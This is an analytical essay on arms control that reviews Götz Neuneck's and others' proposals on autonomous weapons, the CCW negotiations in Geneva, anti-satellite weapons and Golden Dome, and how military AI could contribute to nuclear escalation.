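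The argument from speed is harder to answer. Suppose 50 drones will reach a ship within 60 seconds and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. The ship can fire at only 12 of them, and 38 get through. Less advanced weapons already make similar attacks possible. In September 2019, 25 unmanned aircraft hit Saudi oil facilities in two waves, and Patriot and other air defences failed to stop them. Neuneck thought that such drones were fairly easy to intercept once detected, because they fly slowly, but that air defences were not prepared. He expected a race between drones and anti-drone weapons.

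Neuneck's chapter doesn't directly address the problem of the ship, but he classifies ships' close-range defences as automated, so a limit on full autonomy would not affect them. The ICRC's concern about how long and over what area a weapon operates suggests a better reason to permit them. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles for a few minutes is much easier to predict than a drone that searches a city for a week. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks deep in enemy territory, where jamming cuts the radio link and the weapon has to search a wide area. For such attacks, Neuneck can only point to the risks of error and escalation.

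The political scientist Frank Sauer acknowledges that states find the military value of autonomy hard to give up. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he nevertheless argues for a binding duty to keep meaningful human control, because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. A government losing a war may well judge that balance differently.

Neuneck concedes most on verification, because two drones can look identical while their software gives them different degrees of autonomy. In June 2021, a UN report caused a stir by stating that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked soldiers autonomously in Libya's civil war. Neuneck notes that without the drone itself, investigators could hardly check how it had been operating. He concludes that states could hardly enforce or verify a ban based only on a certain degree of autonomy, and that regulating the conditions of use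 or requiring human control would be easier.

Such rules would be easier to write into military orders, but compliance would not be much easier to check from outside. An observer who sees a truck explode cannot tell whether anyone approved the attack. Neuneck's preferred rules would therefore depend heavily on how much states trust each other's training, command procedures and records.

### Neuneck's proposals and German policy

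Several measures in Neuneck's chapter don't require other states to inspect software. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries to review whether a new weapon is lawful, and Neuneck thinks such reviews could have a preventive effect. The British organisation Article 36, named after this provision, developed the concept of meaningful human control, though he notes that the concept's exact characteristics remain open. He also recommends stricter export controls, more openness about weapons programmes and a permanent assessment of military research.

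In 2017, Neuneck, Christian Alwardt and Johanna Polle examined whether existing treaties might also help, in an expert study for the Bundestag's office of technology assessment. They found that the definitions in several agreements could include unmanned weapons, although the drafters did not have such weapons in mind. The office published a report on autonomous weapons by Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl in 2020.

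| Treaty | Could it cover autonomous weapons? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Probably, if they fit one of its five weapon types | Out of operation; suspended since 2007 |
| New START | Yes, if they are strategic systems meant to carry nuclear weapons | Expired in February |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Disputed, since it is unclear whether combat drones count as cruise missiles | Ended in 2019 |
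| Chemical and biological weapons conventions | Yes, if they help to deliver such weapons | In force; only the chemical convention has verification |

This approach would have saved states from negotiating everything from scratch, and it included inspection procedures that had worked for years. But only the chemical and biological conventions survive, and they do not cover autonomous weapons that fire bullets or conventional explosives.

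Neuneck also mentioned an open letter in which 85 German computer scientists expressed concern about the lack of human control and called for an international agreement. He saw the letter and protests by Google employees against an American military project on image analysis as evidence that some civilian researchers refuse to work on violent uses of their inventions.

By 2026 the parliamentary discussion had become more practical. A member of parliament asked the research service for a brief on when human participation in a decision amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. The service completed it on 6 November, ten days before the CCW Review Conference. According to the brief, autonomous weapons do not in principle violate international law, but they pose central challenges for humanitarian law. The defence ministry has its own guidelines on human control, so German officials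 are already working out how soldiers should supervise autonomous functions, without waiting for a treaty.

### The talks in Geneva

The CCW restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. Neuneck called the CCW experts' progress very slow. The dangers he listed were largely arms races and crises, and he regretted that the experts dealt mainly with humanitarian law and neglected preventive arms control.

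In 2023 the member states told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

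The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their Dutch chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. The text is not binding, but it defines lethal autonomous weapons, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Even Turkey, which produces the Kargu-2, praised the set of elements as a "significant achievement" in the closing debate, according to the UN record. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report failed to show how much progress the experts had made, but it considered the text good enough to start negotiations.

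Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the Review Conference in November launch those negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Farge (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

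The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed that night. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two, the draft would still have committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and they left open whether it will be legally binding.

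The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement in a divided world, while campaigners complained of two more lost years. The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners fear, because the consensus rule is the larger obstacle. Under that rule, Russia could have blocked the final text of a treaty even if it had agreed to negotiate one.

Weapons makers will not wait until 2028. Farge reports growing alarm about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but not yet on a large scale. If the activists are right, governments are too late to stop these weapons from being developed but can still limit their use before it becomes routine.

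Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest that states prepare to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments concluded the landmine and cluster munition treaties this way, and Neuneck counts both among the five cases in which states have banned a type of weapon. Outside the CCW, about a hundred countries could agree on rules without Russian or American consent. Such a treaty would clarify the law for its members and might make autonomous attacks on people less acceptable elsewhere. It would do less to slow the arms race that worries Neuneck, because the countries leading it would probably not join.

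## Space weapons, military AI and nuclear stability

Governments can check what others do in orbit far more easily than they can check the software in a drone, because radars and telescopes can follow most satellites. Yet no treaty specifically bans conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that destroy satellites. Neuneck discusses this gap in a chapter of Hegewisch's *AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control* (2026). The volume, from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, grew out of a Chinese-German conference in November 2025. Neuneck's chapter covers satellites and missile defence but not AI, which IFSH researchers Tobias Fella and Lucian Bumeder address.

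### From a lost satellite to a nuclear alarm

Armed forces use about a fifth to a quarter of all satellites, for reconnaissance, communication, guiding missiles and early warning. Early-warning satellites detect missile launches, so they can give the first sign of a nuclear attack. Neuneck says they had a calming effect in the past, because a government that can see no missiles are coming has less reason to panic. But the United States and Russia also rely on them for launch on warning, the option of firing their own missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. Altmann and Sauer put the time available at 10 to 30 minutes.

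Missile defences threaten satellites because an interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can also hit a satellite in low orbit. The satellite is the easier target because it returns on a predictable path. The United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites of their own in tests with such interceptors. No country has physically destroyed another's satellite, though armies already jam satellite signals in war zones.

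Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are fighting at sea with conventional weapons. A has warning satellites in low orbit that alert its ships to B's missiles and also watch B's nuclear missile bases. B wants its conventional missiles to get through, so it shoots down several of these satellites with missile-defence interceptors. Before the attack, A could have detected a nuclear launch within about a minute, leaving almost half an hour to respond. Now it has to wait for its ground radars, which might detect the warheads 15 minutes before impact. A's leaders cannot tell whether B wanted to help its conventional missiles or hide a nuclear attack, so they disperse their bombers and send more submarines to sea. B sees these movements and suspects that A is about to use nuclear weapons, so both sides now have a reason to fire first, though neither wanted a nuclear war.

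This danger is limited for now because many warning satellites fly in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where interceptors launched from the ground cannot reach them. But newer American missile-tracking sensors fly much lower.

Neuneck also makes the last step sound too automatic when he writes that incoming threats "would immediately trigger a retaliation strike". Under a launch-on-warning policy, leaders can still choose not to launch. He mentions Ukrainian attacks on two Russian early-warning sites, apparently the radar stations that drones attacked in May 2024. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. It might judge an American attack on the same radars very differently.

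Destroying a satellite also creates debris that endangers other countries' satellites. According to a 2025 report on anti-satellite weapons cited by Neuneck, tests by the four countries produced 6,851 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,920 are still in orbit. An accident can do comparable damage. In February 2009 (Neuneck's chapter wrongly gives September), the communications satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided at an altitude of about 800 kilometres. The collision left about 100,000 fragments, about 2,200 of them large enough to catalogue. Because debris can hit the attacker's satellites too, even countries with good anti-satellite weapons have some reason to accept limits.

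### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a plan for a new American missile shield. According to Scientific American's *What's the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* (2025), it was first called Iron Dome for America and later Golden Dome. The German think tank SWP (2025) reports that the White House expected it to cost $175 billion and be complete by 2029. The shield would combine sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. The ABM Treaty once prohibited space-based interceptors of this kind.

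The government argues that Americans should not have to live with the threat of missiles from any country. According to *Golden Dome* (2025), the order called for a defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which covers Russia and China as well as smaller states such as North Korea. Wherever a missile is launched, interceptors in orbit could in principle hit it soon afterwards, before it releases its warheads and decoys. Supporters can also argue that American restraint would not keep weapons out of space. The United States accuses Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and American officials say that Russia and China are experimenting with satellites that are hard to detect.

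Neuneck calls the plan overambitious and unfeasible, partly because of its cost. The cost is high partly because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so at any moment most interceptors are over the wrong part of the world. The United States would need a great many of them to keep a few near a launch site at all times. High costs earlier helped to defeat President Reagan's space-based programme.

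His other main objection is that interceptors in orbit could attack satellites much higher up, including those for early warning, communication and navigation. He calls this an "intolerable threat" to all countries with satellites and expects Russia and China to speed up work on their own anti-satellite weapons.

A missile shield can be both unfeasible and intolerable, because even one that fails against 500 warheads could destroy 20 important satellites. Satellites are fewer than the warheads and decoys in a large attack, and their paths are known in advance. The danger therefore doesn't depend on whether Golden Dome meets its stated aim. Even a partial system could alarm Moscow and Beijing. *‘Golden Dome’ and the Illusory Promise of Invulnerability* (2025), from the think tank SWP, predicts that the United States will build only a fraction of the plan but still make progress in missile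 defence.

### Banning objects or regulating behaviour

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to station nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it doesn't forbid conventional ones. Governments can close this gap by banning certain objects, such as interceptors in orbit, or by regulating what states do with whatever they have. Neuneck proposes measures of both kinds:

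| Proposal | What other states could observe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty against anti-satellite tests | Debris from a destructive test | Interceptors that armies test against warheads instead |
| Pledge not to use missile defences against satellites | Nothing until someone breaks it | The interceptors can still hit satellites |
| List of indispensable warning satellites | Damage to a listed satellite, though perhaps not who caused it | Satellites missing from the list may look like fair targets |
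| Protected zones around important satellites | Any object that comes too close | Jamming, lasers and hacking from outside the zone |
| Ban on interceptors in orbit | Tests and large constellations | Interceptors on the ground |

It is hard to define the objects that a ban would cover. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty banning the placement of weapons in outer space, and they revised the draft in 2014. Critics replied that it did not define a space weapon adequately, would be hard to verify and did not cover missiles launched from the ground. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also ram it, so even a thorough inspection might not reveal its purpose. Neuneck accepts these criticisms but complains that Western governments have offered hardly any serious proposals of their own.

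Rules on behaviour avoid much of this difficulty, because states can agree not to create debris without agreeing on what a weapon is. Britain and other countries promoted this approach in a UN resolution in December 2020. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests with missiles launched from the ground. A ban on such tests is probably the easiest of Neuneck's proposals to verify, since many countries would notice the debris.

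Protected zones are harder to enforce. Suppose a zone extends 100 kilometres around a warning satellite. An inspection satellite approaching at one metre per second would take about 28 hours to reach the centre, which leaves time for a phone call and an evasive manoeuvre. An interceptor travelling at ten kilometres per second would get there in ten seconds. The zone would help to distinguish harmless approaches from suspicious ones, but it would not stop an interceptor.

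Neuneck sees good reasons for the shift towards rules on behaviour, but he thinks states will also need binding, verifiable commitments not to attack specific objects. The record of voluntary measures supports his view. A code of conduct proposed by the European Union failed, and UN expert groups wrote detailed recommendations that often did not win consensus. States also give the UN's register of space objects too little information about their military missions. A UN committee did agree on 21 guidelines for the safe use of space, but the committee deals only with civilian matters.

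Neuneck's proposal mixes the two approaches. A treaty that named 30 warning satellites and forbade attacks on them would regulate behaviour towards particular objects, so nobody would have to define a space weapon. But warning satellites increasingly help to defend against conventional missiles too, as in the scenario, so an enemy would gain a military advantage by attacking them. Neuneck wants the five recognised nuclear powers to exchange such a list, and they would have to give up that advantage. They might do so for satellites whose loss could bring nuclear retaliation, but probably not for every satellite that is useful in war.

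Neuneck overstates what the pledge on missile defences would achieve. He writes that if all militaries made it, nobody could attack objects in space from the ground, but they would keep their interceptors, lasers and jammers. The pledge would still have some value in peacetime, because a government that made it could not openly train its crews to shoot at satellites.

### AI and two kinds of escalation

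Neuneck's statements on AI and nuclear weapons are mostly brief. In his 2025 lecture in Wuppertal, he listed AI among the technologies that states increasingly use as instruments of their rivalry, and separately named a failure of early warning as a possible cause of accidental nuclear war. That July he took part in a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago, and he reported its call for more dialogue about the scientific, legal and military implications of AI in Physik Journal (2025). Even his 2026 brief with Hallberg and Al-Shahristani doesn't explain in detail how AI might lead to nuclear war.

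In Hegewisch's volume, Fella and Bumeder use "accidental escalation" for cases where nuclear weapons are used without the leader's decision or against it, for instance because a machine malfunctions. In "inadvertent escalation", a leader decides to use them, but because of false or misread information, or in a situation that neither side intended when the conflict began. The satellite scenario is an example of inadvertent escalation.

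Keeping a human in the loop, so that no weapon launches without a person's decision, guards against accidental escalation. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this principle in 2024, and Britain and France have also committed themselves to it. Russia is the only recognised nuclear power that hasn't. Fella and Bumeder suspect that such silence is strategic, because a state that fears losing a conventional war may want its enemies to worry that its nuclear weapons could slip out of control. If they are right, warnings about the dangers of AI will not persuade Russia to make the commitment as long as it feels weaker than NATO in conventional forces.

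A human in the loop does much less to prevent inadvertent escalation. Suppose that on the first night of a war, an AI system combines satellite images, radar data and phone locations into a list of 200 targets. An officer has 20 seconds to confirm each one. Target 81 is a launcher that can carry conventional or nuclear missiles, but the screen shows only "missile launcher, 94 percent". She confirms it, like the 80 before it. The other side sees an attack on its nuclear forces and moves its remaining launchers out of their bases, which looks like preparation for a nuclear strike. A person approved every attack and the leaders still control their nuclear weapons, but they are much closer to using them.

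SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, shares the concern about AI outside nuclear systems, warning that it may shorten the time for decisions and that autonomous weapons able to find nuclear forces could threaten a country's ability to strike back.

AI could also make a crisis safer. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that the risk of inadvertent escalation could fall greatly if AI in early warning and reconnaissance gave leaders more time. Fella and Bumeder expect AI to help both those who hunt for mobile launchers and those who hide them, and they note that fake trucks still work well against AI tracking. Much of the benefit of earlier warning depends on how armed forces use the extra time. If software detects a launch three minutes sooner, a president can use that time to check the report, but only if the military has not already built those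 minutes into a faster attack plan.

Fella and Bumeder therefore recommend changes to the systems around the human. Targeting software should flag any target with a possible link to nuclear forces. Both radar and heat sensors should confirm an incoming attack, because the same fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. States should also spread early warning across many satellites, so that losing one matters less. This last measure would make Neuneck's protected zones harder to draw, because it is easier to draw them around five large satellites than around 500 small ones.

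In a book that Marischka reviewed in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (2026), the AI researcher Karl Hans Bläsius argues that an event is certain to happen eventually if its probability stays permanently above zero. This is true if the probability stays above some fixed level. With a constant risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war reaches 50 percent after 69 years. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, the chance that a war ever happens is about 18 percent, although the risk never reaches zero. Modest measures can therefore make a large difference if governments keep adding to them.

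### Europe, China and the German debate

The volume's contributors hope that Europe and China can work on these problems while Washington and Moscow are hardly talking. Neuneck suggests joint seminars and visits to space facilities. Fella and Bumeder want governments to discuss AI and nuclear risk in the G7, in groups such as BRICS that have no Western members, and between armed forces. They also see a task for Germany at home, because European planners have little experience in judging how a strike on an opponent's nuclear systems might escalate. Germany, Poland, Japan and other countries without nuclear weapons are acquiring missiles capable of such strikes. Michael Staack, a political scientist, asks China to explain why its arsenal has grown from about 300 to 600 warheads.

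Some evidence suggests that such diplomacy can help. In November 2022, when many officials feared a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine, President Xi and Chancellor Scholz jointly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Oliver Meier of the European Leadership Network recalls in Hegewisch's volume that American officials later called statements by China and India a "helpful, persuasive factor". But Xi could warn Russia without giving up any Chinese weapons.

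A joint pledge not to use missile defences against satellites would require more of both sides. China has tested missile-defence interceptors, and the treaty it drafted with Russia would not ban them. Twenty-three European states belong to a missile-defence initiative that will include interceptors able to operate above the atmosphere, and Germany has joined an American-led military coalition for operations in space.

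Bauer and Wu (2026) make a similar case for dialogue in *China-Europe cooperation on arms control, disarmament, and non-proliferation*. They argue that China and Europe see each other as less of a direct threat than the United States and China do, or than Europe and Russia do. They list ten areas for cooperation, including talks on the risks and opportunities of new technologies, but none deals specifically with space.

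In Germany, the debate over such ideas is mainly about Russia. Max Mutschler describes two camps in Wissenschaft & Frieden's *Abschreckung vs. Rüstungskontrolle?* (2026). One expects Russia to threaten the Baltic states and demands massive rearmament, a view that has largely prevailed in German politics since 2022. The other thinks an attack on NATO is unlikely and fears that more weapons will make Russia rely more on its nuclear arsenal. Mutschler would combine deterrence with arms control by fortifying the Baltic states enough to make an invasion fail, while seeking limits on long-range missiles. Such missiles could hit targets far behind the front, which would force Russia and NATO to decide quickly in a crisis.

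Two days before New START expired, Neuneck's organisation, VDW (2026), published a statement by its study group on European security, which called the end of the treaty a historic turning point. The group hoped that mutual restraint would allow talks on limiting strategic missile defences. VDW also urged Europe to hold its own negotiations with Russia. The German peace research institutes are less wary of AI. In Friedensgutachten's *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), they want Germany and Europe to build their own AI expertise, though they oppose forcing universities to work with the armed forces.

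Staack writes that nobody should expect German initiatives on arms control. He proposes a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which would require NATO to change its doctrine. A German government could more easily support Neuneck's pledge on missile defences, which would not require that change. But the government would still need to persuade the United States, whose interceptors at NATO's bases in Europe can reach low orbit.
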